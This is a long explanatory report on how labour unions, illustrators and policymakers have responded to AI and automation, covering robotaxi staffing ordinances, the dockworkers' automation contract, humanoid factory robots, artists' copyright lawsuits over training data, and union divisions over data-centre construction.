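Labour had a clearer success in Massachusetts in 2026. The governor's office considered adding a clause to an economic development bill to let driverless-car companies such as Waymo operate in the state. It dropped the clause after meeting labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 of the state's gig workers, according to *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026), which relies on Boston Globe reporting. Rideshare drivers in most of the US have no union because federal law generally treats them as independent contractors, with no right to bargain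 together.

By late 2026 neither side had the law it wanted. Waymo's cars were driving in Boston with a person behind the wheel. Drivers' unions rallied against the company in neighbouring Cambridge in October. In November a former state transport secretary, Jamey Tesler, was still urging the state to set up oversight before driverless cars became widespread, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Getting ahead of the driverless era in Massachusetts* (2026).

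### A monitor on the minimum wage

Minneapolis came closer to requiring a person in the car. In October 2026 its council passed an ordinance that would have required every driverless taxi, from October 2027, to carry a "human monitor" who had a driving licence and earned at least the minimum wage. Councillor Robin Wonsley, one of the ordinance's main supporters, argued that automation has a record of displacing workers, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026).

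Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the measure, calling it "a back door ban". Seven of the 13 councillors had voted for it, two short of the nine needed to override him. The override attempt failed on 15 October, FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026) reported.

Frey's description was fair. Staffing a robotaxi with a monitor for 16 hours a day at $16 an hour, roughly the city's minimum wage, would cost about $93,000 a year. The company would still have to pay for the sensors and software that were meant to make a driver unnecessary. Few companies would start a service on those terms. The ordinance would probably have protected drivers by keeping Waymo out, and created few jobs for monitors.

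If Waymo had come anyway, the drivers might have done badly. The reported terms did not reserve the monitors' jobs for them, and someone who had bought a car to work for Uber would still have had the loan to repay. Said Mohamed, who drives for Uber and Lyft and helps organise other drivers, spoke of people who had "invested their entire life in this industry" (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026).

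Other places have put off a decision. Neighbouring St Paul asked its planning commission to study safety, data and worker protections before deciding on any rule. In Illinois, a bill on driverless cars had stalled by November as rideshare drivers warned of job losses (Shepherd, 2026, *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*).

As revised in November, a bill in Washington, DC, would let each company run up to 200 driverless vehicles and would give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, writes that no other city has tried this combination. The city could also decide how many vehicles one remote operator may watch. The bill would slow the shift to driverless cars and give drivers some power to negotiate over it, without paying anyone to sit in a self-driving car, but it would not save every driver's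 job.

### Would a person make the vehicle safer?

The crash evidence suggests that driverless taxis are safer than human drivers. Waymo estimates that in their first 70 million miles, its vehicles had crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag about 80 per cent less often than comparable vehicles with human drivers. Understanding AI reports that several traffic safety experts consider the company's research credible, and that human drivers in other vehicles clearly caused a large majority of the crashes. In a 2024 study covering 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

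Waymo contributed to both analyses, and neither can show whether driverless cars reduce deaths. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have less than one fatality in 70 million miles. The results also cover only taxis, so they are weak evidence of how a fully loaded lorry will behave on a motorway, and the Teamsters have the most members at stake in trucking.

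Crash rates leave out other problems too. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses, and driverless taxis have got in the way of emergency crews, which led San Diego's council to ask for more safeguards, according to *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026). A person in the seat could move a car out of a fire engine's path, but there are cheaper ways to deal with this. Since July 2026, California has required driverless cars to carry a two-way voice link so that nearby emergency crews can talk to a remote operator, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

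Another limitation of these studies is that Waymo compared a machine on its own with a human driver, while the bills and the Teamsters call for a machine with a human watching it. The figures therefore do not show whether adding the human would make the machine safer. It might, but people are poor at staying alert when nothing happens for hours. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone.

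Safety is therefore a weak reason to require a monitor in every taxi, though it remains a reasonable one for trucks until there is comparable evidence about them. Some of the campaign's leaders doubt the technology. Darlene Lombos, head of the Greater Boston Labor Council, said "the tech is not there" in the Worcester Business Journal's *Union pushes back against bill blocking municipalities from banning autonomous cars*. But she also warned that 70,000 app-based drivers and tens of thousands of Teamsters in the state would lose their work to driverless vehicles, which could only happen if the vehicles were good enough to use.

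The Teamsters use "safety" to mean that a truck does not hit anyone, while the AI safety movement worries mainly about losing control of AI. A truck that never crashed and always stayed under its owner's control would address both safety concerns, but it could still put a driver out of work.

### Who pays for the job

Without the safety argument, the case for mandatory staffing rests on livelihoods. Jamal Osman, a Minneapolis councillor, pointed out that drivers spend their earnings on rent and groceries in the city, while money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". According to MPR News' *St. Paul council members join Minneapolis in push for regulating driverless rideshare* (2026), supporters in St Paul cited an estimate that rideshare drivers generate $561 million of economic output across Minnesota. That figure measures what drivers contribute now, not what the state would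 lose, because passengers who paid lower fares would spend the savings on something else and some drivers would find other work. The loss would still fall heavily on the state's rideshare drivers, more than half of whom are immigrants.

The burden of keeping drivers is spread much more widely. Passengers pay more for rides, and shoppers pay more for anything that travels by lorry. Disabled people lose an alternative to drivers who refuse to carry them. The most serious objection is that keeping Waymo's cars out means more people are hurt in crashes, if the company's figures hold up.

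If a city only wanted to protect drivers' incomes, it could tax driverless rides and give the money to drivers, which would cost passengers less than paying a driver in every car. Drivers have reason to distrust this offer, because a later council could cut the payments more easily than it could put drivers back in cars. A job also gives workers the power to strike, which compensation does not. Rideshare drivers have little of this power, but dockworkers have a great deal.

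### The dockworkers' strike and the 2025 contract

On 1 October 2024 about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association walked out at ports from Maine to Texas over pay and automation. It was the union's first coast-wide strike since 1977. In June the union had called off talks because a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using an automatic gate to process lorries without union labour.

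The strike lasted three days. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, offered a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years, and the dockworkers returned to work while the two sides negotiated over automation until January. The union's president, Harold Daggett, wanted to keep out both semi-automated and fully automated equipment. The employers wanted more semi-automated cranes, which stack containers by themselves and pass control to a remote operator for the riskier moves around lorries. In December Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union.

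The two sides reached a deal on 8 January 2025, and nearly 99 per cent of those voting approved it in February. The contract runs until 30 September 2030. It bars fully automated terminals and fully automated equipment, meaning machinery that works with no human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on workforce protections and staffing levels.

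Daggett therefore did not get the ban he wanted. An employer can still bring in the disputed cranes once the two sides agree on how many people will work with them. The West Coast dockworkers of 1960 had given up their staffing rules in exchange for a fund and a promise of no layoffs, whereas the East Coast dockworkers kept a say over staffing and also won a large pay rise.

They could do so because ships could not unload without them, whereas a fully automated terminal could have kept operating through the strike. Staffing rules therefore protect the union's power to win future pay rises as well as its members' current jobs. Importers see that power as a reason to automate, since a small number of workers can close the ports on half the country's coastline, and everyone who buys imported goods pays for the delay.

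Safety on the docks means not being crushed by a container or struck by a vehicle. Remote-controlled cranes may well reduce that danger by moving people away from the machinery, so safety is a poor basis for the union's case, which is mainly about who does the work.

### Hyundai's humanoid robots

Car workers have worked alongside robots for decades, but those robots mostly weld or paint from a fixed position. A humanoid robot could move around a factory built for people and take over jobs that fixed machines cannot do. In January 2026 Hyundai presented Atlas, a humanoid made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and announced plans to use it at its plant in Georgia from 2028. Atlas would start by sorting parts and move on to assembly by 2030.

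Hyundai's union in South Korea replied that month that no robot using the new technology would enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. The union feared that Atlas would succeed and that the company would then shift work to plants full of robots, so it wanted a rule two years before the first robot was due.

Later in January South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, who generally has good relations with labour, answered that society could not avoid the change and had to adapt to it. But since March 2026 his government's labour law has also allowed unions to lawfully dispute management decisions that affect working conditions. A union can now argue that bringing in robots is such a decision, though the law does not give it a veto.

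The Korean union's larger weakness is that Hyundai plans to use Atlas first in Georgia, where the union has no members. A contract in Ulsan, Hyundai's main base in South Korea, could keep robots off the line there without stopping the company from building more of its cars in America.

### Consultation in Europe

Workers in the European Union usually have a right to be consulted before an employer makes a decision like Hyundai's, but they can seldom block it. A 2002 directive requires all but small employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, but employers may then go ahead despite objections.

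Some countries give workers more than this. In Germany the works council, a body that employees elect, must agree before an employer introduces technology capable of monitoring staff. Many AI systems fall under that rule because they record what their users do. The council may also bring in an expert, at the employer's expense, when it has to assess AI. These powers let it bargain over a new system, but because the veto is about surveillance, it may not cover a machine that replaces a worker without monitoring anyone.

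Legal rights to consultation have not yet led to many agreements on AI in Europe. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working life, reports that 20 per cent of the service-sector unions studied had a collective agreement covering AI, and 42 per cent were in talks. These figures are shares of unions rather than workers, and they count an agreement that promises a yearly meeting the same as one that guarantees jobs.

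## Illustrators: consent and payment for training data

Dockworkers and car workers object to what machines will do, but illustrators object first to how companies built AI image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. Developers train these systems on a huge number of existing pictures, many of which they took from the internet without asking. Illustrators say companies used their work, without consent or pay, to build something that competes with them.

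Many illustrators are freelancers with no union or single employer, so they cannot bargain for a contract clause on AI as screenwriters did. Instead, they have protested, lobbied and filed copyright lawsuits. They blame the companies that build AI more than the clients who use it. On that point they are closer than most unions to people who fear that AI could cause human extinction.

### The protest on ArtStation

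Many professional artists in games and film show their portfolios on ArtStation, a website owned by the games company Epic Games. In early December 2022, AI-generated images began appearing on its home page. On 5 December the Bulgarian artist Alexander Nanitchkov complained on Twitter that AI art was "created on the backs of hundreds of thousands of artists and photographers", as Edwards reported in *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation*. Nanitchkov also made a graphic of a red "no" sign over the letters "AI". Thousands of users posted it to their portfolios, and by 14 December it had flooded the site's trending page, according to PetaPixel's *Artists Stage Mass Online Protest Against AI Image Generators* (2022).

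The protesters had several complaints. Jon Neimeister, a lead artist on the game Smite, told 80 Level that art directors, who look for people to hire on ArtStation, would leave the site if AI images flooded it. A user quoted in Creative Bloq's *Wow, the ArtStation homepage is getting seriously trolled right now* enjoyed playing with an image generator, but thought it "beyond disrespectful" to show its output beside work that had taken hundreds of hours. Another artist, happyrock, wrote in *Special New Artwork You Don’t Want To Miss* that "AI scraping is theft".

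ArtStation did not ban the images. It promised a tag that artists could add to forbid AI training on their work, but left the tag off by default, according to PC Gamer's *World's biggest art portfolio site embroiled in user protest against AI art*. With an opt-out system like this, a developer may use pictures by anyone who has died, left the site or never heard of the tag. Many artists want an opt-in system, which would allow only pictures by people who had agreed.

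Matthew Barnett noted that month in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022) that artists were also organizing to hire a lobbyist for stricter copyright law. The Concept Art Association was seeking donations for the effort.

### The artists' lawsuits

In January 2023 the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in a federal court in California. According to the research project Knowing Machines, they alleged that the companies' models had been trained on billions of images without permission, and that pictures generated "in the style" of an artist also infringed copyright.

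Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case that October. McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their copyrights, which American law requires before an artist can sue, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt* (2023). Orrick also doubted that illegal training would make every picture from a generator illegal. But he let the claim about training itself go ahead, according to Fenwick's *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. The artists' lawyers added seven more artists and a fourth company, Runway, and in August 2024 Orrick allowed all their copyright claims to proceed. Butterick, one of those lawyers, wrote in *The end of the beginning* that this was not a win and "only means we get to start".

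The artists have not got much further. In September 2026 Orrick gave them more time and moved the main hearing to 29 September 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). At that hearing, more than four and a half years after the case began, he will consider whether he can decide it without a trial and whether the artists can sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

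Other artists sued Google in April 2024 over its image generator, Imagen, according to *Google LLC and Alphabet Inc. Accused of Copyright Infringement*, an announcement by their lawyers at Saveri Law Firm. The case, which now includes authors, is stalled over whether so many people can sue as a group. Google's broad licences to content on its platforms complicate that question, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google’s Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026). The judge had still not decided in October 2026, according to PayAuthors. Her decision matters because few illustrators could afford to fight Google alone.

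### When copying is fair use

These cases will probably depend on fair use, a rule in American law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A "transformative" use, one that gives the work a new purpose, is more likely to be fair.

Two California judges applied this rule to books in the same week of June 2025. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training its Claude model on books was "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He also approved of buying printed books and scanning them. But Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies, he wrote in a summary that Sookman (2025) reproduces.

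Judge Vince Chhabria reluctantly ruled for Meta in the other case. He thought AI could "flood the market" with images, songs and books, harming human creators even if it copied no particular work. This might not hurt famous authors, but it could "prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed", he wrote, as quoted in Publishers Weekly. The authors suing Meta had barely raised this argument and offered too little evidence for it. Chhabria expected authors with better evidence to win often.

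His theory suits illustrators well. Neimeister had warned of much the same harm in 2022, saying that AI images would drive art directors away from the site where they found new artists. But a judge will want proof, such as a fall in commissions, which can also have other causes. Expert reports in the Andersen case are due from 8 December 2026.

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims against it won final approval in July 2026, according to Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*, but it does little for illustrators. According to Mondaq, Alsup had limited the claimants to copyright owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries and that had an ISBN or an Amazon identification number. A picture on ArtStation has neither number, and developers can also gather pictures from public web pages, where it is harder to accuse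 them of piracy.

Artists got more encouraging news on 29 September 2026, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine. ROSS's contractors had written about 25,000 training memos using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points in Westlaw, a service owned by Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had copied Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete with it directly, so the use was not fair.

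Illustrators also say that companies copied their work to compete with them. But ROSS's system only found passages in existing court opinions and wrote nothing new, and the Third Circuit's rulings do not bind courts in California. Lawyers disagree about how broadly the ruling will apply. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, thinks it should worry generative AI companies (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court damaged fair use.

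Image companies have reason to care about cases over text, which may be decided before those over images. In late October 2026, Midjourney and Runway asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI against authors and news publishers in New York, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

### What a licence would fix

Illustrators and their supporters often treat three complaints as one: that copying without permission is wrong, that generated pictures take artists' income, and that machine-made pictures are not art. If a company licensed and paid for every picture in its training data, that would resolve the first complaint but not necessarily the other two.

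A licence would remove the legal complaint about copying, but the artist might still have no say, because employers usually own the copyright in what their staff draw. A games studio could license twenty years of concept art to an AI company and pay nothing to the people who drew it. Screenwriters have a similar problem, since their 2026 contract requires studios to disclose training licences but not to share the money. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, which must now show their lawyers its training data, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). If the studios win damages, they don't have to share them with illustrators.

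Licensing would leave illustrators' complaint about income almost unchanged, because a licensed generator could draw a castle just as quickly as an unlicensed one. The fees would probably help only a little. If a developer paid $1.5 billion, the amount of Anthropic's settlement, for three billion pictures, each picture would earn 50 cents, and an illustrator with 2,000 pictures online would get $1,000. Few illustrators could hold out for more, because a developer with billions of pictures to choose from does not need any one person's.

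Copyright protects particular pictures, not a general style, so a client could still ask for something that resembles an illustrator's work. Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt have used a version of this defence against a seller of car photographs, arguing that their generated pictures copy only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026).

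Paying for training data would not address the complaint that machine-made pictures are not art. The ArtStation user who found them disrespectful was comparing a typed prompt with years of practice. Someone could hold this view even if no artist had lost any money. Labels or separate galleries would address it better than a copyright ruling.

Consent has become so prominent partly because it is the easiest of these complaints to take to court. But illustrators could win their consent cases and still lose their livelihoods. AI alignment would not protect the livelihoods of illustrators or actors.

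### Barnett's case against an alliance

Barnett's essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry that AI could cause human extinction. Some of his friends thought they should side with the artists, whom he called "neo-luddites", because anything that slowed AI would leave more time to solve alignment. Barnett was sympathetic to delay but disagreed with siding with the artists to get it.

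He thought cheap art was good. He felt for artists who would lose income, but thought the value of "nearly free, personalized entertainment" was "truly massive" and too great to give up to protect their pay.

Barnett also thought copyright rules were poorly suited to reducing catastrophic risk. A law that restricts only data leaves developers free to advance through computing power and algorithms, so it changes what kind of AI they build as well as how fast. He suggested that if Congress allowed training only on works out of copyright, talking to the resulting AI might be like talking to someone from over 95 years ago. Alignment researchers might also lose access to data they needed. Lifting the restriction later could cause a sudden jump in capability, and a bad law might be hard to replace. He preferred to argue openly for rules designed to prevent extinction, though he thought backing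 poorly designed rules might be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI was less than five years away.

Some readers replied that artists wanted something less drastic. One understood them to want developers to ask permission first, pay, or both, and to treat pictures as carefully as they already treated music. This commenter asked whether Dance Diffusion, a music generator built under tighter data limits, was any less aligned than Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. That is a fair challenge to Barnett, who gave no example of a data limit that had made a system harder to align.

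Others argued that a strong limit on data would clearly slow AI, whereas any harm to alignment was speculative. One critic said a rule should be judged by how much it would hinder alignment research compared with risky research. Barnett had not shown that alignment researchers depend more on copyrighted data than others do. One commenter who supported him argued that AI systems pick up human values by imitating people, so learning from fewer people would make them worse at picking up those values. Another feared that copyright would slow responsible Western developers but not reckless ones elsewhere.

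The most technical reply imagined three levels of data and computing power:

1. The lowest is enough to build very powerful AI if a developer knows all the right algorithms and ignores alignment.
2. A higher level is enough to build an aligned version, because safeguards use up resources.
3. The highest is enough to build powerful AI by brute force with today's incomplete algorithms, and the result would probably be unaligned.

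If the levels fall in this order, the best limit is between the second and third, which blocks brute force but allows a safe design. A limit below the first level would give people more time, but if governments relaxed it gradually, developers could build the unsafe version before the safe one became possible. The commenter was unsure of the order and called the conclusion uncertain. Nobody knows where the levels are, so the model is a better reason to be unsure about a particular copyright bill than to support or oppose it.

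The most practical reply was that people who fear extinction are too few to write the rules themselves, so they should look for demands they share with artists and judge each proposal separately. One commenter who tried this thought labels on AI content would be slightly good for safety, but could not decide about opt-in training. Barnett partly agreed, explaining in the comments that he was asking people to be careful rather than to refuse to work with artists. He would not support paying for the lobbyist, and one of his critics agreed that this was a poor use of money.

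Barnett's case for cheap art drew less discussion. One reader replied that the kind of society people want to live in is a question for democratic politics. Another participant agreed that the winners should, in theory, compensate the losers, but could not see a fair way to do it that people would not abuse. Compensation is harder to arrange than it was on the docks in 1960, when employers had a register of the men they owed. But if cheap art is worth as much as Barnett thought, there should be plenty of money to compensate the losers.

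So far copyright has not deprived developers of data, as Barnett feared, or slowed them much, as some of his critics hoped. Under Alsup's ruling, a company can buy a book and train on it without asking the author. A win for the artists could change that, but a rich developer would probably pay for licences, and paying for data does not make a system easier to control. Barnett was right that copyright rules are poorly suited to the risk. But his exception has become harder to dismiss, because the five years he mentioned end in December 2027 and AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote.

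### Narrow AI and general AI

Many people in the AI safety movement would ban or pause general AI and keep narrow AI. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as drawing pictures or reading X-rays, while a general one could do most human mental work. A system that can only draw is unlikely to escape human control, so the policy addresses the danger they fear most. They can also tell supporters of technology that its benefits would remain.

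A ban on general AI would not solve the problem for illustrators, because they compete with a narrow system. Midjourney could stay in business under a complete ban, and image generators might improve faster if investors moved their money into narrow AI. Taxi drivers are in a similar position, since a self-driving car only needs to drive. Bookkeepers and office managers, whose jobs mix many kinds of task, have more to gain from a ban.

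The distinction is imperfect because general chatbots can also make pictures. A ban that withdrew existing chatbots would remove some of the illustrators' competition, which a ban on future superintelligence would not do.

An opt-in rule for pictures has the opposite weakness. It could badly hurt a company that makes image generators but would barely affect one that trains a general system on code and licensed text. Illustrators and people who fear extinction could campaign for both measures together, but each group would have to trust the other to keep campaigning after winning its own.

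## Data centres: the split among American unions

Construction unions want companies to build more data centres, while some unions of nurses and office workers want to slow or limit them. AI takes work from illustrators as it spreads, but it creates work for electricians because it runs on huge numbers of computers, and the data centres that house them have to be built and connected to power. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quotes Arthur Wheaton, who directs labour studies at a Cornell University centre in Buffalo: "One loses, the other might gain."

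### What construction workers gain

Data centres made up only 2.3 per cent of American construction spending in spring 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026), but they mattered a great deal to building workers because other construction was shrinking. *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that without data centres, private non-residential construction spending in June would have been nearly 8 per cent lower than a year earlier. In July, data centre spending reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all of the month's growth in non-residential construction.

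Electricians, plumbers and other building workers rarely have a permanent job. When they finish one building, they rely on their union to find them the next, and they live on unemployment benefits until it does, so a long boom changes their lives. The public radio station KTTZ (2026) reported that data centres provide close to half the current work of Local 26, the electricians' union branch for the Washington, DC, area. One of its fourth-year apprentices, who earns $43 an hour, had just moved up to 60 hours a week, which with overtime pays at least $3,000 a week before tax. He was saving for a home for himself and his seven-year-old daughter. Fortune (2026) reported that a boilermakers' branch in south-western Pennsylvania, which had recruited no apprentices for four years as power plants closed, was assembling a class of more than 200.

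Data-centre construction is also about one-third union, three times the rate for construction as a whole, according to an industry survey estimate cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

Some members are less happy with the projects than their leaders are. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) draws on interviews with members of nine union branches. An electrician working 58-hour weeks on an Amazon site in California described crews "working on top of each other". An apprentice in Columbus, Ohio, said contractors there hired mostly apprentices and a lower tier of temporary workers, with hardly any fully qualified electricians to train them. Both used false names because union officers do not want members to criticise the projects in public. A few interviews cannot show how common such complaints are,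 but officers' statements are also a poor guide to members' views when officers discourage criticism.

### Deals with AI companies

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million members, announced a partnership with OpenAI on 11 March 2026. OpenAI promised money for a nonprofit that prepares people for union apprenticeships. The announcement (NABTU, 2026) also lists "policy development" and "project entitlement", the permission a developer needs before it can build, as subjects for joint work. The partnership therefore covers politics as well as training.

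The alliance made similar arrangements with Meta and the investment firm BlackRock. In April it joined Microsoft in offering construction workers free AI courses, according to Axios' *Microsoft partners with construction unions on AI boom* (2026). The same month it signed a labour agreement with OpenAI and Oracle to build a campus in Saline Township, Michigan, for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. By summer about 700 union members were working there. Many residents and local lawmakers had opposed the project, Truthout (2026) reported, but the alliance's president, Sean McGarvey, attended the ground-breaking in June with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the state's governor.

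Hollywood's unions bargained over what studios may do with AI. The partnership with OpenAI, as announced, covers who builds the data centres and does not limit how anyone uses the AI that runs in them.

In return, the companies get allies whom local politicians find hard to dismiss. Mike Monroe, the alliance's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that unions' standing in the community is part of what they offer. "It's helpful to have us in the room," he said. According to Labor Notes, union officers encourage members to attend county hearings in their work clothes.

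In May the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) asked its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any moratorium, or legal pause, on building data centres. It wrote a social media post for them to use and built an online toolkit, according to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026). Unions were also lobbying on state rules, from California to New Jersey, according to Plautz's *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (2026). By October, Bomey reports, the electricians' and plumbers' unions had formed a partnership with OpenAI and Blackstone, a property and finance firm, to fight moratoriums. The coalition says it wants "common-sense" regulation, according to Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers*.

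### Slaiman and Turner

Two union officials debated the issue in newspapers. Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, wrote in the New York Times in August 2026 that data centres were "the best opportunity in generations for blue-collar workers". He added that readers could not keep streaming films, banking online or talking to chatbots without them. He argued that if unions "reflexively say no", the jobs will go to states where unions are weaker.

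Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union (OPEIU), replied in the Guardian in September. In Mills Rodrigo's summary, Turner wanted the whole labour movement to unite against building data centres because of the technology they make possible. Labor Notes reports that the union's leaders are mainly worried about employers using AI to break unions, watch staff and automate jobs.

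Slaiman is right about the jobs, at least in the short term. The Atlantic's *The Data Center Panic Is Overblown* describes research by the economists Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, who compared counties that opened data centres with similar counties that did not. Data centres raised total local employment by 4 to 5 per cent and construction employment by 11 per cent. These gains are larger than critics would expect. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* says that electricians who travel from project to project often fill the best-paid construction jobs, and cites an Indiana power company's finding that data centres create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries. Data centres use so much power that both findings can be true. However, the comparison between counties does not measure jobs lost to AI elsewhere, such as a bookkeeper's job in another state.

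Faiz Shakir, Senator Bernie Sanders's chief political adviser, objects that the construction jobs are temporary while the jobs AI destroys would have lasted. That will not persuade many electricians, because their careers are a series of temporary jobs. They have more reason to worry about what happens when the boom ends. Stephen Lerner, who has organised workers for fifty years, warns of this in *It's Time for Labor to Join the Fight Against Data Centers*, published by In These Times. He writes that building Washington's metro in the 1970s and 1980s kept the area's union workers so busy that smaller projects went to non-union firms faster than before. He says the unionised share of American construction workers has fallen from 80 per cent at the end of the Second World War to 11 per cent now. If data centres have the same effect, the hundreds of new apprentices could finish their training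 just as the big projects run out, with non-union firms doing most of the other work.

Slaiman's point about everyday services is weaker, because most of them ran in existing data centres before the current boom. Chatbots are the only one of his examples that clearly depends on the new construction, and they are what Turner objects to.

His warning about weaker unions is reasonable when one state acts alone, but less so as more states act. Labor Notes reports that five states have suspended approval of new data centres, 14 more are considering it, and about 700 cities and counties have bans or pauses. Companies also want sites near fibre-optic hubs and cheap electricity, which limits where they can build. Under a national ban, the jobs could not move to another state, though companies might build abroad.

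Turner's practical problem is that union members do only about a third of data-centre construction, so if every union electrician refused the work, contractors could hire non-union ones for much of it. Union building workers could delay many data centres, but unlike the dockworkers who closed the ports in 2024, they probably could not stop them without a law.

He is also asking a great deal of electricians, who would have to give up good pay now so that office workers, most of them strangers, might keep their jobs later. Electricians have some interest in those jobs because they wire offices too, and an employer that replaces its staff needs less office space. But that loss is distant and uncertain, while the overtime pay is immediate. A union that wanted their support would probably have to find them other work, such as upgrading the electricity grid.

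In *The time is now to embrace data centers*, Hutsell (2026), a union official, urges fellow boilermakers to support the projects because the hours they work on them fund their pensions and health care. He calls concerns about water, electricity rates and noise "legitimate" but does not mention the people AI might replace. He argues that progress cannot be stopped and that "the question is where" companies will build. May and Paris criticised the same assumption in Hollywood because they thought it weakened actors. It is convenient for boilermakers, because if data centres will be built anyway, helping to build them does no extra harm.

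### Would stopping data centres save jobs?

A local ban on data centres can keep out noise and protect a water supply, but it does very little to protect local office jobs. If an Ohio county refuses a data centre, its electricians lose the construction work, and its insurance clerks can still lose their jobs to an AI system running in Virginia or overseas.

A national ban on new construction would do more, but existing models would still be available. More than 4,000 data centres already operate in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law, so an employer who can replace a copywriter with a current model could still do so after the ban. Limits on construction would also not stop employers from using AI to justify cutting labour costs, which Mills Rodrigo says they have begun to do whether or not AI can do the work.

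A national ban would mainly affect how fast AI improves and how much it costs to use. If demand for computing kept growing while supply did not, prices would rise, and some employers would find it cheaper to keep their staff. This would protect workers most in jobs that need AI to work for hours at a time or need models better than today's, and least in jobs that a model can already do cheaply. The benefit would shrink over time if developers improved their software to get more out of the same computers.

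So the ban would provide a delay, which can help workers, as it did on the docks in 1960, when employers waited for men to retire instead of dismissing them. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, made a similar argument to Bloomberg Law, saying that "we got to slow down and have some regulation in place" so that employers do not use AI to monitor or displace workers. On this view, the regulation protects the jobs and the pause gives Congress a reason to pass it. If Congress let the pause expire without passing anything, most of the threatened workers would be no better protected than before.

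A ban on building data centres suits people who fear extinction better than people who fear replacement. Those who fear extinction worry mostly about systems far more capable than today's, which developers may need many more data centres to train. A ban would leave existing models in use, which this group can accept but which is the main problem for workers whose jobs those models can already do. Both groups would be disappointed if the construction moved abroad.

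### The AFL-CIO

Most of these unions belong to the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions representing nearly 15 million workers. Because it has to speak for both the electricians and the flight attendants, it has demanded strict rules on how employers use AI but left the building of data centres alone.

The AFL-CIO set out its principles in October 2025, when it launched its Workers First Initiative on AI. It wants employers to negotiate with workers before adopting AI, and to give advance notice if the technology will eliminate jobs. Workers who lose their jobs would get income support and retraining. Under the principles, a person would review automated decisions about hiring, pay, discipline and dismissal, and workers could appeal against them. Workers could also override an AI system's decision without punishment, especially where lives are at stake. The federation wants developers to get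 consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work. It also wants unions involved in publicly funded AI research, and heavy fines for companies whose systems cause harm.

These demands would matter to a nurse or a warehouse worker, and a construction union loses nothing by supporting them. The principles do not mention data centres. Nor do they mention loss of control or extinction, although Lorena Gonzalez, the head of California's labour federation, said at the launch that unregulated AI posed "an existential threat to workers, the public and humanity". In its launch statement, the AFL-CIO called for "AI safety", by which it meant protections at work and for personal data. The AI safety movement usually means something else by the phrase.

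The federation's language had become harsher by its June 2026 convention in Minneapolis. The resolution it passed there, AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of promoting "false, utopian visions" based on technology that is often flawed. It calls for laws in every state, a stronger safety net, and the power for workers to decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. It says politicians must choose between supporting Big Tech's drive for profit and supporting working people.

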